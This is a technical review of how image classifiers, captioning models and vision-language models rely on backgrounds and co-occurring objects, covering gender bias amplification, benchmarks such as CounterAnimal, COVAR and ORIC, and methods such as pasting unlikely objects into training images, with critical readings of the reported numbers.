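Amplification was high in networks too small to recognise the objects well, lower in medium-sized ones, and higher again in the largest. More training data reduced amplification, but it was also low with very little data, perhaps because the networks hadn't yet learned the correlation. The amount of regularisation (a penalty on large weights) that minimised amplification was nearly three times the amount that maximised accuracy, so engineers may have to give up a little accuracy to reduce amplification.

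Gender is a less clear-cut signal than inverted colours, so these curves may not apply to photographs of people. But the same reasoning would explain why a model predicts the gender of a small, distant snowboarder from the snowboard, which is easier to see than the person's face.

### Captions that guess gender from the scene

A captioning model writes a description one word at a time and can call someone a man, a woman or simply a person. Burns, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Women also Snowboard*, tested whether such models choose the word by looking at the person. They compared a standard model with their own, called Equalizer, on COCO pictures:

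| | Standard model | Equalizer |
|---|---|---|
| Women: right gender | 46.3% | 57.4% |
| Women: wrong gender | 34.1% | 13.0% |
| Women: no gender | 19.6% | 29.6% |
| Men: right gender | 75.1% | 59.0% |
| Men: wrong gender | 4.2% | 4.6% |
| Men: no gender | 20.7% | 36.4% |

The standard model mislabelled women as men eight times as often as it mislabelled men as women. Its training pictures showed about three times as many men as women, so it could have made these errors by defaulting to "man" regardless of the scene. However, training on equal numbers of men and women hardly helped, and the model still mislabelled 33.8 per cent of women.

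The researchers also covered one small square of the picture at a time and recorded which square mattered most for the word "man" or "woman". For the standard model, that square lay on a person in only 42.8 per cent of cases, compared with 21.3 per cent for a random point. Individual objects also had large effects. Human captions described 40 per cent of people with motorcycles as men, while the standard model's captions described 81 per cent as men. Some of that increase may come from the model writing "man" where people would write "person", because the total includes people described with neutral words.

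Equalizer adds two terms to the training loss. The first applies to images with the person covered and penalises any difference between the probabilities of "man" and "woman". The second applies to uncovered images and penalises a high probability for the wrong gender word relative to the right one. The model can still use "person" when it is unsure, and it does so more often than the standard model, which explains why it names fewer men correctly.

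Equalizer still inferred gender from the rest of the picture. With the people covered, it produced roughly two male captions for every female one, instead of equal numbers. Wang and Russakovsky also found captions in which it corrected the gender but added stereotyped errors about the objects, so the bias shifted from inferring gender from objects to inferring objects from gender. They suggest that captions could often just say "person", which would remove the problem of inferring gender entirely.

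### Gender cues outside the person

Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, measured how much different parts of a picture reveal about gender. They call any visual cue that correlates with the gender label a gender artefact. They trained a separate classifier on each altered version of the pictures and measured its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random picture labelled "female" above a random picture labelled "male". Guessing gives 50 per cent. These are the results for COCO:

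| What the classifier received | AUC |
|---|---|
| Whole picture | 93.4% |
| Person on a black background | 92.7% |
| Background, with the person's silhouette blacked out | 79.6% |
| List of the labelled objects | 75.4% |
| Background, with a box around the person blacked out | 70.8% |
| Size, shape and position of the box alone | 58.0% |
| Average red, green and blue of the picture | 58.0% |

The background contains information about gender. Some of the 70.8 per cent probably comes from the box, because people labelled "female" tend to take up more of the picture. The colour result may be because many men appear on grassy sports fields and many women appear in close-up. But adding the background to a visible person raised the AUC by only 0.7 points, so the background may not help a classifier much unless the person is hard to see.

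Removing every gender cue from images looks infeasible. Even a list restricted to 10 randomly chosen object categories predicted gender with an AUC of 58.0 per cent, and deleting the tennis rackets, kitchens and colours from a picture would leave little for an object classifier to recognise. Meister and colleagues therefore recommend measuring a model's accuracy separately for each gender group and training it to work well for both, instead of trying to remove gender cues from the images.

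They also examined a version of Wang and colleagues' method that erases parts of the picture, and found that 76.8 per cent of the erased pixels were background. By their measurements, people fill only 13 to 18 per cent of the average picture, so erasing pixels at random would take an even larger share from the background. The method does damage the scene, but it doesn't seem to erase the background in preference to the person.

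### What bias benchmarks measure

Researchers test vision-language models for gender bias by comparing their answers about photographs of women and men. The photographs also differ in background and objects, so a difference in the answers may not be a response to gender. Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, examined four collections of such photographs. Classifiers given only a list of the objects in each photograph predicted gender correctly 71 to 81 per cent of the time, and those given only the background did so 58 to 66 per cent of the time.

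The researchers then altered the surroundings and asked six open models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, questions such as "Is this person selfish?" The bias score was the percentage of "yes" answers for men minus the percentage for women. Slightly blurring the background changed some scores by more than 160 per cent, and masking 10 per cent of the objects changed one score by 49 per cent. Making the pictures brighter or darker had little effect.

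The percentage changes are large partly because the original scores were small. For LLaVA-OneVision on COCO pictures, the score changed by 166 per cent when it went from −1.1 to −3.0 percentage points. Such changes can still alter a ranking. On one collection, masking objects moved Qwen2-VL from the least biased of five models to the second most biased.

Hirota and colleagues' results don't fully support their conclusion that the benchmarks reflect spurious features rather than gender bias. If the background had caused LLaVA-OneVision's gap, blurring the background should have reduced the gap, but the gap nearly tripled. The background may have been hiding a response to gender, or the blur may have made the model rely more on the person. The experiments show that the score depends on the surroundings, so a small gap on one set of photographs is weak evidence that a model treats women and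 men alike. The researchers sensibly recommend publishing each bias score with how much it changes when the surroundings change.

Measured bias amplification in image generators also depends on the baseline. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) compares generated pictures of workers with labour statistics. Gen-4 exaggerated the gender imbalance of occupations by 44 per cent relative to US figures, while Nova Canvas reduced it. A generator could show more imbalance than the labour figures just by reproducing its training pictures, so this isn't necessarily amplification in Zhao and colleagues' sense. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) reports that generation settings can change the amount of bias without retraining.

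### Other attributes and the limits of the labels

Most of these measures would work for race or age, but the experiments mainly concern gender. Burns and colleagues describe an earlier result about race, in which models used the presence of a Black person as evidence of basketball even though Black and white people appeared about equally often in the collection's basketball pictures. The likely reason is that white people were far more common in the rest of the collection. For example, if 900 pictures show white people and 100 show Black people, with 40 basketball pictures in each group, basketball accounts for 40 per cent of the pictures of Black people but only 4.4 per cent of the pictures of white people.

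The gender labels are a weakness of all this research. Nobody asked the people pictured how they identify, and the two categories leave out anyone who fits neither. Meister and colleagues warn that a classifier trained on such labels may learn little more than which label tends to go with objects such as umbrellas.

The labels can also contain guesses based on the scene. Burns and colleagues noticed that annotators call a snowboarder a man even when the person's gender isn't visible. A model that makes the same guess counts as correct, so its measured error is too low. Such guesses also strengthen the correlation between snowboards and men in the data, which can make a model seem to only reproduce a correlation that the annotators partly created.

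## How reliance changes with model size, design and training data

A more accurate model does not necessarily depend less on an object's surroundings. Xiao and colleagues tested networks on ImageNet-9, their nine-class set of recombined objects and backgrounds. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to be better at naming a missing object from its background alone, but they also tended to lose less accuracy when the background was misleading (a smaller "background gap").

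### Better at reading backgrounds, less misled by them

Five networks of different designs, all trained on the nine classes, show both trends:

| Accuracy on whole photographs | Accuracy on backgrounds alone | Background gap |
|---|---|---|
| 86.7% | 41.5% | 22.0 points |
| 95.7% | 43.6% | 17.3 points |
| 96.3% | 43.6% | 14.3 points |
| 97.2% | 45.1% | 12.6 points |
| 97.6% | 45.7% | 13.0 points |

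The trends are compatible because a network can get better at using backgrounds and need them less often. Suppose a network recognises the object without help in a share q of the pictures. In the rest, it answers with whatever class the background suggests, and it reads the background's class correctly in a share r of cases. Its accuracy on backgrounds of the right class is q + (1 − q)r. On random backgrounds it is q + (1 − q)/9, because a random background suggests the right class one time in nine. The gap is therefore

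(1 − q) × (r − 1/9)

If q rises from 0.70 to 0.85 and r from 0.40 to 0.50, the gap falls from 8.7 to 5.8 points, even though the network is now better at predicting the class from the background. This rule is too simple to reproduce the measured scores, because the background can also affect a real network's prediction when the network partly recognises the object.

Whether reliance has fallen also depends on whether it is measured as a difference or a ratio between error rates. The least accurate network in the table had an error rate of 45.8 per cent on random backgrounds and 23.8 per cent on backgrounds of the right class, a difference of 22.0 points and a ratio of 1.9. For the most accurate network, the rates were 22.0 and 9.0 per cent, a smaller difference of 13.0 points but a larger ratio of 2.4. The difference is more useful for judging how often a model will fail, while the ratio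 is more informative about how much of the remaining error comes from the background.

Networks trained on all of ImageNet follow the trend less closely. EfficientNet-B0 and ResNet-50 have almost the same ImageNet accuracy (77.2 and 77.6 per cent), but their gaps are 11.9 and 6.0 points. The difference must come from something in their design or training.

Xiao and colleagues suggest two reasons why networks have become better at using backgrounds. High accuracy may require background signals, or the training methods and designs may favour background features even when the object alone would be enough. They find the shrinking gap encouraging because it suggests that networks can become less sensitive to backgrounds without losing accuracy.

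### Noise on the object and noise on the background

Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity to Foregrounds, Backgrounds, and Visual Attributes*, used a measure that allows for differences in overall accuracy. They outlined the objects in about 26,000 ImageNet pictures of ten classes, then added random noise either to the object or to the background. If A is a network's accuracy with noise on the object, B its accuracy with noise on the background, and M the mean of the two, its relative foreground sensitivity is

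(B − A) / (2 × min(M, 1 − M))

The denominator is the largest difference possible for a given mean, so the score runs from −1 to 1. It is positive if noise on the object lowers accuracy more than noise on the background does. A network with 60 per cent accuracy when the object is noisy and 80 per cent when the background is noisy gets 0.2/0.6, or 0.33. A network with accuracies of 90 and 95 per cent gets 0.05/0.15, which is also 0.33, although its accuracies differ by only 5 points.

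By this measure, adversarial training made ResNets more sensitive to the background relative to the object. This surprised the researchers because engineers use adversarial training, which uses pictures with small alterations designed to cause errors, to make networks more robust. Contrastive training, which teaches a network to match related pairs such as a picture and its caption, was also associated with lower sensitivity to the object relative to the background, in both ResNets and transformers. Transformers became relatively more sensitive to the object as the noise grew stronger.

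These results are for damaged backgrounds rather than misleading ones. Noise removes what the background depicts but also adds an unfamiliar texture, so a network could do badly on a noisy background even if it doesn't use the original background to recognize objects.

### The same animals on easy and hard backgrounds

CLIP, the best-known contrastive model, learned from captioned pictures on the web. It loses less accuracy than networks trained on ImageNet on many test sets of unusual pictures, but researchers designed most of those sets around the weaknesses of those networks. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduced a test built around CLIP's weaknesses.

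The CounterAnimal dataset uses photographs from iNaturalist, a site where people record wildlife. The researchers labelled each photograph's background by hand, for example as snow, grass or water, and ran a small CLIP model on the pictures. For each animal, they kept the photographs with the background on which the model was most accurate (the easy group) and those with the background on which it was least accurate (the hard group). They dropped animals for which the background made little difference, which left 45 classes with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. The small model recognised 97.6 per cent of polar bears on snow and 70.9 per cent on grass.

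The researchers then tested other CLIP models, which had to choose among all 1,000 ImageNet category names. The table shows the drop in accuracy from easy to hard photographs, in percentage points, for two sizes of model and five sets of training data:

| Training data | ViT-B/16 (smaller) | ViT-L/14 (larger) |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | 20.9 | 17.6 |
| LAION-2B | 20.0 | 16.0 |
| OpenAI's private collection | 16.5 | 15.1 |
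| DataComp-1B (filtered) | 16.1 | 9.4 |
| DFN-2B (filtered) | 14.4 | 10.2 |

LAION-2B has about five times as many images as LAION-400M, but the extra data reduced the drop by less than 2 points. Stricter filtering of the data reduced it more. The drop was also smaller in larger models. With LAION-2B, it fell from 20.0 points for ViT-B/16 to 12.6 for ViT-H/14 and 10.6 for ViT-bigG/14, the largest model.

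These figures have the same problem as the background gap. ViT-B/16 misclassified 26.8 per cent of the easy photographs and 46.8 per cent of the hard ones, 1.7 times as many. ViT-bigG/14 misclassified 12.4 and 23.0 per cent, 1.9 times as many. The ratio was also about 1.9 for ViT-L/14, whether it was trained on LAION-2B or DataComp-1B. Larger models and better data thus roughly halved the error rate, but it was still nearly twice as high on hard backgrounds as on easy ones.

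A small drop can also mean that a model recognises very little. A CLIP model trained on a small sample of DataComp's pictures dropped by just 0.01 points, because it recognised almost none of the animals on any background.

Wang and colleagues addressed this by also comparing each model's accuracy on hard photographs with the accuracy expected from its results on easy ones. They report that model size and data quality still helped more than extra data did. This supports the ranking of the three factors, but the raw drops in accuracy are still not a good measure of how much reliance has fallen.

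### Are ImageNet networks really more robust?

Surprisingly, networks trained only on ImageNet had smaller accuracy drops than many CLIP models. Their drops ranged from 7.7 points for ConvNeXt-L to 20.3 for AlexNet. Wang and colleagues conclude that ImageNet networks are more robust to the background cues in CounterAnimal.

When a CLIP model and an ImageNet model are about equally accurate on the easy photographs, the gap between them on the hard ones is sometimes small. The CLIP model ViT-L/14, trained on LAION-2B, scored 82.2 per cent on easy photographs and 66.3 per cent on hard ones. ResNet-101, trained on ImageNet, scored 81.8 and 68.2 per cent, a lead of 1.9 points on the hard photographs. When ViT-L/14 is trained on DataComp-1B instead, it is 1.6 points behind ConvNeXt-L on the hard photographs. The gap is larger for other closely matched pairs. For example, VGG-11, an ImageNet network,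 is 7.4 points ahead of a CLIP ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-2B.

How the researchers chose the groups matters more. They selected backgrounds on which one CLIP model did badly, and other CLIP models are likely to share some of its errors. To their credit, they tested this by building a second version, CounterAnimal-I, with an ImageNet ResNet-50 doing the selecting:

| Model | Training data | Drop, CLIP selected | Drop, ResNet-50 selected |
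|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 15.4 points | 27.7 points |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 10.0 points | 18.4 points |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 7.7 points | 12.7 points |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 20.0 points | 16.5 points |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 16.0 points | 15.8 points |
| CLIP ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 10.6 points | 12.4 points |

On the second version, the ImageNet networks generally do worse than CLIP. Across all the models tested, their drops ranged from 12.7 to 27.7 points, compared with 9.4 to 21.0 for CLIP. So neither version can show that one family is more robust in general.

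Wang and colleagues attribute the reversal to differences in training data, which lead the two families to learn different pairings of animals and backgrounds. They found some direct evidence by searching LAION-5B, a larger collection from the same source, for each animal's name and counting the backgrounds in the top 100 results. The easy background was more common than the hard one for 36 of the 44 animals they list. But for arctic foxes, grass (hard) was slightly more common than snow (easy), so the rarity of hard backgrounds doesn't explain every case.

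The selection also reflected some quirks of the small CLIP model, which had the largest drop of all, at 30.2 points. Its drop fell to 23.5 points when the researchers replaced the phrase "A photo of" with an average over 80 phrasings, and they concluded that the selection had mainly overfitted the phrase. For one animal, another CLIP model with the same size and training data did 9 points better on the supposedly hard background.

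The comparison between designs is more stable than the comparison between families. In both versions, ConvNeXt-L had the smallest drop of the ImageNet networks, and the transformer ViT-B/16 had a smaller drop than ResNet-50. ConvNeXt-L was also the most robust of the 13 networks that Piekarek and Szyc tested on pasted objects. ConvNeXt-L and ResNet-50 are both convolutional, so the division between convolutional networks and transformers can't explain this order. Larger networks didn't always do better either. On CounterAnimal, ImageNet's ViT-L/16 had a slightly larger drop than ViT-B/16 (11.1 against 10.0 points). These networks also differ in training, so it's hard to credit the design alone.

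### Why captions don't prevent it

Wang and colleagues argue that training CLIP on captions does not reduce its reliance on backgrounds, even though captions can name an animal and the grass behind it separately. They prove this for a simplified case.

In this case, a picture consists of two numbers, one for the object and one for the background. The object's number averages 1 for one class and −1 for the other, with standard deviation σ. The background's number averages μ or −μ, with standard deviation s, and its sign matches the class in nearly all training pictures. If the background is strong enough, with μ at least (σ² + 2)/2, then on pictures where it suggests the wrong class, the error of a linear CLIP model trained on enough data is at least about

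1 − Φ(κ), where κ = (σ² + 2 − 2μ) / √[(1 + σ²)²σ² + (2μ − 1)²s²]

Φ(κ) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below κ. With σ = 1, μ = 2 and s = 0.5, κ is −1/2.5 = −0.4, so the model is wrong at least 66 per cent of the time. A matching bound puts its accuracy at about 98 per cent or more when the background suggests the right class. The theorem shows that matching pictures with captions doesn't by itself stop a model from using the background when the background is the stronger and cleaner signal. It assumes that condition, so it doesn't show that this happens in ordinary photographs.

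The researchers also tried this with real networks. They took nine kinds of object from COCO and gave each kind its own background colour in 80 per cent of the training pictures. In the test pictures, the objects had colours that belonged to other kinds. These are the results for a CLIP ViT-B/16:

| Further training | Usual colours | Colours of other objects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 71.2% |
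| Captions naming the object | 97.9% | 21.0% |
| Captions naming the object and the colour | 97.1% | 1.7% |
| Ordinary classifier training | 94.8% | 1.3% |

Captions that named the colour did not separate it from the object. Captions naming only the object did better here, but a ResNet-50 trained the same way scored 0.8 per cent on the changed colours, below the 5.3 per cent from ordinary training. Neither method was consistently better. The test is extreme, because plain colours are much easier to learn than real scenery, but it shows how quickly further training on biased pictures can create a reliance that the original CLIP model hardly had.

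### How much of the drop comes from the background

CounterAnimal compares different photographs, so a polar bear on grass may also be farther away or partly hidden. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, tested how much of the drop remains without the background. They cut out the objects in each photograph with a segmentation program, put each one on plain grey, and cropped and enlarged the result. For each photograph, they kept the cut-out to which CLIP gave the highest probability of the correct label.

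The drop did not vanish, though it should have if the backgrounds caused all of it. It fell from 15.0 to 8.5 points for OpenAI's ViT-L/14, but hardly changed for two models trained on filtered data, staying at around 10 points for a ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp-1B and around 6 points for a ViT-H/14 trained on DFN-5B. Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that the hard photographs may be inherently harder, by roughly 8 to 10 points.

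That casts doubt on the apparent benefit of filtering. If difficult photographs cause the remaining drop for these two models, the models may already rely very little on the backgrounds in CounterAnimal, and the original drop overstates their reliance.

The size of the remainder is uncertain, though. With a different segmentation program, the drop for OpenAI's ViT-L/14 shrank only to 12.7 points. A program may cut out a vulture less cleanly from branches than from open sky, which would preserve a difference between the groups. Enlarging the animals could reduce the difference if those in the hard group were originally smaller. A cut-out chosen for its match with the correct label could also include some background. On a set of bird pictures, this method chose something other than the bird in 5 of 100 cases.

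*Concept Regions Matter* raises a similar objection by examining what causes the errors. It groups the patches of an image into clusters with similar content, such as the animal or the water, then blocks the network's attention to one cluster at a time and measures how much the image's match with a label falls. An error counts as background-driven if the clusters that support the wrong label lie mostly in the background.

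The CLIP ViT-B/16 in this study misclassified 32.1 per cent of the easy photographs and 46.6 per cent of the hard ones. Only 6.2 per cent of the errors in the easy group and 7.3 per cent of those in the hard group were background-driven, or 2.0 and 3.4 per cent of the photographs in each group. Background-driven errors therefore account for 1.4 points of the 14.5-point drop in accuracy. About 60 per cent of the errors were confusions between animals that look alike, such as a jaguar labelled as a cheetah.

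This probably underestimates the role of backgrounds. A background can support the correct label, and moving the animal elsewhere removes that support. Suppose a network can barely tell a jaguar from a cheetah by its coat, and a forest background usually leads it to answer "jaguar". On a road, the network might answer "cheetah" based only on the coat. The method would attribute this error to the animal, although the network would have been right with the usual background. The method also misses correct answers that depend on the background, because they aren't errors. In one example, the network identified a water ouzel, a bird of fast streams, from the surrounding water.

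### New backgrounds and smaller objects

In CounterAnimal, pose and distance vary along with the background, so *Concept Regions Matter* introduces COVAR, a collection of edited pictures. It starts with 50 ImageNet pictures for each of 33 classes, including zebras, stoves and submarines. An image generator, instructed to leave the object unchanged, gave each picture 20 new backgrounds, such as a living room or a snowy landscape. Further edits changed the object's size, angle or position, for a total of 396,000 pictures.

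On COVAR, new backgrounds lowered the accuracy of CLIP's ViT-B/16 by an average of 23.8 points. The loss ranged from almost nothing to more than 50 points, depending on the class. COVAR has no equivalent of ImageNet-9's same-class pictures, so some of this loss may come from the editing.

The results for larger models are less encouraging than those from CounterAnimal. The last column here multiplies each model's error rate by the share of its errors that were background-driven:

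| Model | Training data | Accuracy on new backgrounds | Background-driven share of errors | Background-driven errors, share of all pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 59.7% | 16.9% | 6.8% |
| ViT-H/14 | LAION-2B | 60.2% | 16.4% | 6.5% |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 61.6% | 17.8% | 6.8% |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 62.2% | 15.7% | 5.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | DataComp-1B | 55.7% | 14.2% | 6.3% |
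| ViT-B/32 | DataComp-1B | 55.8% | 23.6% | 10.4% |

ViT-bigG/14 was 1.9 points more accurate than ViT-L/14 but made background-driven errors just as often. Models trained on the filtered data did slightly better. Bersch and colleagues also found that unsuitable backgrounds affected all 35 models they tested.

The number at the end of a name like ViT-B/32 is the width of the model's patches in pixels. ViT-B/32 divides the picture into patches with four times the area of ViT-B/16's, so each patch is more likely to contain both object and background. *Concept Regions Matter* concludes that smaller patches consistently reduce reliance on the background. The two DataComp models fit this conclusion, but OpenAI's don't. On new backgrounds, 14.0 per cent of the errors made by OpenAI's ViT-B/32 were background-driven, compared with 15.6 per cent for its ViT-B/16.

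Shrinking the object had a much larger effect than changing the model. When the generator shrank the object by extending the scene around it, the accuracy of ViT-L/14 with DataComp-1B fell from 62.2 to 32.6 per cent. The share of its errors driven by the background doubled to 30.2 per cent, so these errors occurred in about 20 per cent of all pictures, up from 6 per cent. In one example, CLIP recognised an African elephant beside a railway, but labelled a smaller version of the same elephant "freight car". A model's reliance on the background therefore also depends on how clearly the picture shows the object.

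### Scale and unusual companions

Data and model size also seem to affect co-occurrence bias differently. Gairola and colleagues compared typical and atypical COCO photographs and found a gap of 9.5 points for CLIP, which trained on about 400 million captioned pictures, and 11.0 points for OpenCLIP, a model of the same size that trained on about 2 billion. The 1.5-point difference is too small to show that more data makes the bias worse, especially as the two collections also differ in content, but the fivefold increase in data clearly didn't remove the bias.

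For the detector Co-DINO, replacing ResNet-50 with the larger Swin-L narrowed the gap from 9.5 to 5.4 points, and it was 5.6 points after longer training. The two backbones differ in design as well as size, since Swin-L is a transformer and ResNet-50 is a convolutional network.

How engineers adapt a model to a task can matter as much. The gap for DINOv3 fell from 8.6 to 5.5 points when Gairola and colleagues trained all its weights on COCO instead of only a new last layer. On their generated scenes, the average gap fell only from 23.9 to 22.2 points, so the fully trained network still depended heavily on familiar combinations.

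### Models that answer questions

Vision-language models that answer questions include a language model, which has its own learned associations between scenes and objects. These could add to the associations the image encoder has learned.

Wang and colleagues tested two early models of this kind on CounterAnimal, giving them 20 names to choose from. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy was 10.0 percentage points lower on the hard group than on the easy group, and OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 had a gap of 14.3 points on the same task. LLaVA-1.5's drop was larger relative to its accuracy on the easy photographs, which was 40.1 per cent compared with CLIP's 86.4 per cent. Its accuracy fell by about a quarter, and CLIP's by about a sixth.

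ORIC, the benchmark of unexpected and missing objects that Li and colleagues also used to test detectors, consists of questions about whether a particular object is in a picture. The researchers began with 50 questions from an older benchmark, half with the answer "yes" and half with "no". They kept each picture and answer but changed the object. For a picture of a baseball field, they replaced "Is there a baseball bat?" with a question about a vehicle that was also in the picture. For a rural scene with a cow, they replaced a question about an absent truck with one about an absent sheep.

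| Model | F1, original questions | F1, changed questions |
|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro-7B | 96.0 | 58.0 |
| InternVL3-9B | 96.0 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 98.0 | 58.3 |
| GPT-5 | 100.0 | 60.8 |

F1 here is the average of separate scores for "yes" and "no" answers, and random guessing would give about 50. The changed set has only 50 questions, so each score on it is uncertain by more than 10 points, but a fall of nearly 40 points in all four models is far too large to be chance.

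Li and colleagues argue that visual difficulty can't explain the fall because the pictures are identical, but the models had to find different objects in them. A vehicle at the edge of a baseball field may be small and blurred, and it is easier to mistake a cow for a sheep than for a truck. "Vehicle" is also a vaguer word than "baseball bat". When the researchers checked the changed questions with CLIP, the new objects that were present matched the picture less well. This could be because the objects didn't suit the scene, but a small object would also match less well.

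The full benchmark has 2,000 questions about 1,000 COCO pictures. For the "yes" questions, GPT-5 received a list of the larger objects in each picture and picked out smaller ones as unexpected. For the "no" questions, CLIP picked absent objects that seemed to fit a similar picture. Qwen3-VL-8B had the highest F1 (79.6), followed by GPT-5 (78.6). GPT-5's score may be a little low because the "yes" questions are about the objects it had picked as unexpected.

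The researchers also compared objects of similar size. GPT-5 found 67.9 per cent of the small unexpected objects, compared with 78.2 per cent of the small objects in the older benchmark. For large objects, it found 84.3 per cent of the unexpected ones and 94.3 per cent of those in the older benchmark. The other three models compared this way also did worse on unexpected objects in every size group, by at least 9.9 points. So size doesn't explain the whole effect, although the groups are broad and the unexpected objects could still be smaller on average within each group. Wrong labels probably explain little, since a manual check of 300 questions found errors in about 2 per cent.

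A model's score also depends on how readily it answers "yes". Llama-3.2-11B-Vision answered "no" to every question, which gives an F1 of 33.3 regardless of what the images show. EVE-7B, which has no separate image encoder, answered "yes" 77 per cent of the time and scored 51.6. GPT-5 and Qwen3-VL-8B had a slight bias towards "no", so they missed unexpected objects more often than they reported absent ones.

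Model size did not predict scores well. VILA1.5-13B scored 60.4, well below the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B. Asking Qwen3-VL-8B to reason step by step lowered its F1 slightly, to 78.5. The newest models in the comparison, GPT-5 and Qwen3-VL, date from 2025, so later models may score differently.

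## Methods that reduce reliance on context, and what they cost

Larger models and better-filtered training data reduce reliance on context but don't remove it, so researchers have also tried to reduce it directly. They change the training images, how the network learns from them, or which part of each image it receives. Each method also shows how much accuracy a network loses when it uses less context.

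A method is an improvement only if it raises accuracy in unfamiliar settings while maintaining accuracy in familiar ones. A smaller gap between the two isn't enough, because the gap also shrinks when both accuracies fall but the familiar one falls further. This happened when Gairola and colleagues trained the detector Co-DINO with Mosaic, a common training technique that joins four pictures into one, instead of standard training. The score on atypical COCO photographs fell from 44.0 to 39.7 mAP and the score on typical ones fell from 53.2 to 46.1, which narrowed the gap from 9.2 to 6.4 points.

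### Random backgrounds

Xiao and colleagues trained a network on ImageNet-9 objects pasted onto backgrounds from random classes. This network was 17.3 percentage points more accurate than one trained on the original photographs when tested on random-class backgrounds, and 22.3 points more accurate on next-class backgrounds, which always come from a different class than the object. On backgrounds without objects it scored 15 per cent, not far above the 11.1 per cent expected from guessing.

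The new network was 11 to 19 points less accurate on ordinary photographs than the network trained on the original photographs, a range calculated from other results in the same study. The network trained on the original photographs scored 86.0 per cent on ordinary photographs and 53.6 per cent on random-class backgrounds. The new network scored 17.3 points higher on random-class backgrounds, or about 70.9 per cent. Its accuracy varied by at most 3.8 points across the five test sets that contain the object, so it must have scored between 67.1 and 74.7 per cent on ordinary photographs.

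Ignoring the background probably accounts for only part of this loss. The new network was trained only on cut-outs with rough edges on tiled scenery, not on ordinary photographs. The original network scored 73.8 per cent on tiled backgrounds of the object's own class, which look equally artificial but still provide a clue to the right answer. By the same reasoning, the new network lost at most 6.7 points there. However, tiled scenery may be less informative than a real background, so context could be worth more than 6.7 points.

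### Erasing companions

Shetty and colleagues kept the original photographs in the training set and added edited copies. In each copy, they erased one randomly chosen object by inpainting and removed its label. The training set therefore included images of keyboards with the monitor erased, which kept the "keyboard" label, and images of monitors with the keyboard erased, which did not.

They also tried a stricter version, which penalises the violations they had used to measure co-occurrence bias, such as a higher score for "keyboard" without the keyboard than without the monitor. They tested both versions on COCO and on UnRel, a collection of real photographs of unusual combinations, such as a dog riding a bike:

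| Training | COCO (mAP) | UnRel (mAP) | Violations, strict count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 60 | 50 | 34% |
| With edited copies | 61 | 54 | 32% |
| With edited copies and the penalty | 60 | 52 | 25% |

Neither version lowered the COCO score, so the classifiers showed no measurable loss in performance in familiar settings. However, the version with the fewest violations did not score best on UnRel. The UnRel score is better evidence because violations are measured on inpainted pictures, and a network trained on such pictures can learn to recognise traces of the inpainting, which don't help with real photographs.

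The results for segmentation were less consistent. With edited copies in training, the overlap score for sidewalks rose from 0.40 to 0.46 in streets without cars but fell from 0.67 to 0.65 in streets with them. The score for roads rose from 0.68 to 0.72 without cars and stayed at 0.86 with them. The results also depended on how the researchers chose which objects to erase. Erasing random objects lowered the average score over all categories from 0.377 to 0.320, because the inpainting program filled the holes left by beds and sofas badly. Favouring objects the model already segmented well, and penalising it for still detecting them after they were erased, raised the average to 0.385.

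Gairola and colleagues tried a similar method on a newer network, DINOv3, with worse results. They erased one category from training pictures that contained exactly two. The gap on their generated scenes narrowed only from 20.0 to 18.2 points, the gap on COCO widened from 4.8 to 5.2, and overall accuracy on COCO fell by 0.8 points. They argue that erasing co-occurring objects teaches a network to recognise objects alone, which doesn't prepare it for objects in unusual combinations. This is plausible, but the two studies also used different networks and edited different pictures, which could also explain the worse results.

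### Pasting in unlikely companions

Anchor-Atypicality Sampling, which Gairola and colleagues introduced in 2026, adds strange companions instead. It takes the category of the largest object in a training picture as the anchor, a, and pastes in cut-outs of other objects at random sizes and positions. The probability of choosing category j is proportional to

exp(β × A(a, j)), where A(a, j) = (1 − NPMI(a, j)) / 2

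NPMI is the co-occurrence score described earlier. The researchers set A to 1 for pairs that never appear together in a COCO training image. β controls how strongly the rule favours unlikely pairings. At β = 0, every category is equally likely, and the researchers used β = 3.5.

Suppose the anchor is a toaster and its NPMI with microwaves is 0.53, as in the earlier example. A is then 0.235 for a microwave. Toasters and giraffes never appear together in COCO's training pictures, so A is 1 for a giraffe, and the rule chooses a giraffe

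exp(3.5 × (1 − 0.235)) ≈ 15

times as often as a microwave.

The researchers apply the rule late in training, after the network has trained with ordinary pasting. They also add 7,805 generated scenes of unlikely combinations, then average the network's weights with those from the run without these changes. The table compares the full recipe with simpler ones for DINOv3. Simple Copy-Paste adds objects from another real photograph. X-Paste adds objects from a pool of real and generated cut-outs, regardless of which objects typically appear together.

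| Training | COCO, typical (F1) | COCO, atypical (F1) | Generated, typical (F1) | Generated, atypical (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 79.8% | 74.3% | 89.7% | 67.5% |
| Mosaic | 71.0% | 67.0% | 74.7% | 68.0% |
| Simple Copy-Paste | 78.8% | 75.1% | 91.4% | 87.1% |
| X-Paste | 80.2% | 76.1% | 93.8% | 94.4% |
| X-Paste with the full recipe | 80.6% | 76.8% | 94.6% | 95.5% |

The full recipe meets the criterion for an improvement on both image sets. The gap fell from 5.5 to 3.9 points on COCO and from 22.2 to −0.8 points on the generated scenes, and all four scores rose.

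X-Paste alone achieved nearly all of this, with gaps of 4.1 and −0.7. The sampling rule may add little because choosing evenly among 80 categories already produces mostly strange combinations. Over four training runs, the COCO gap averaged 4.2 points for X-Paste and 4.1 for the full recipe, so the rule's effect on that gap is too small to distinguish from chance. The rule did consistently add about a point on scenes whose objects never appear together in COCO.

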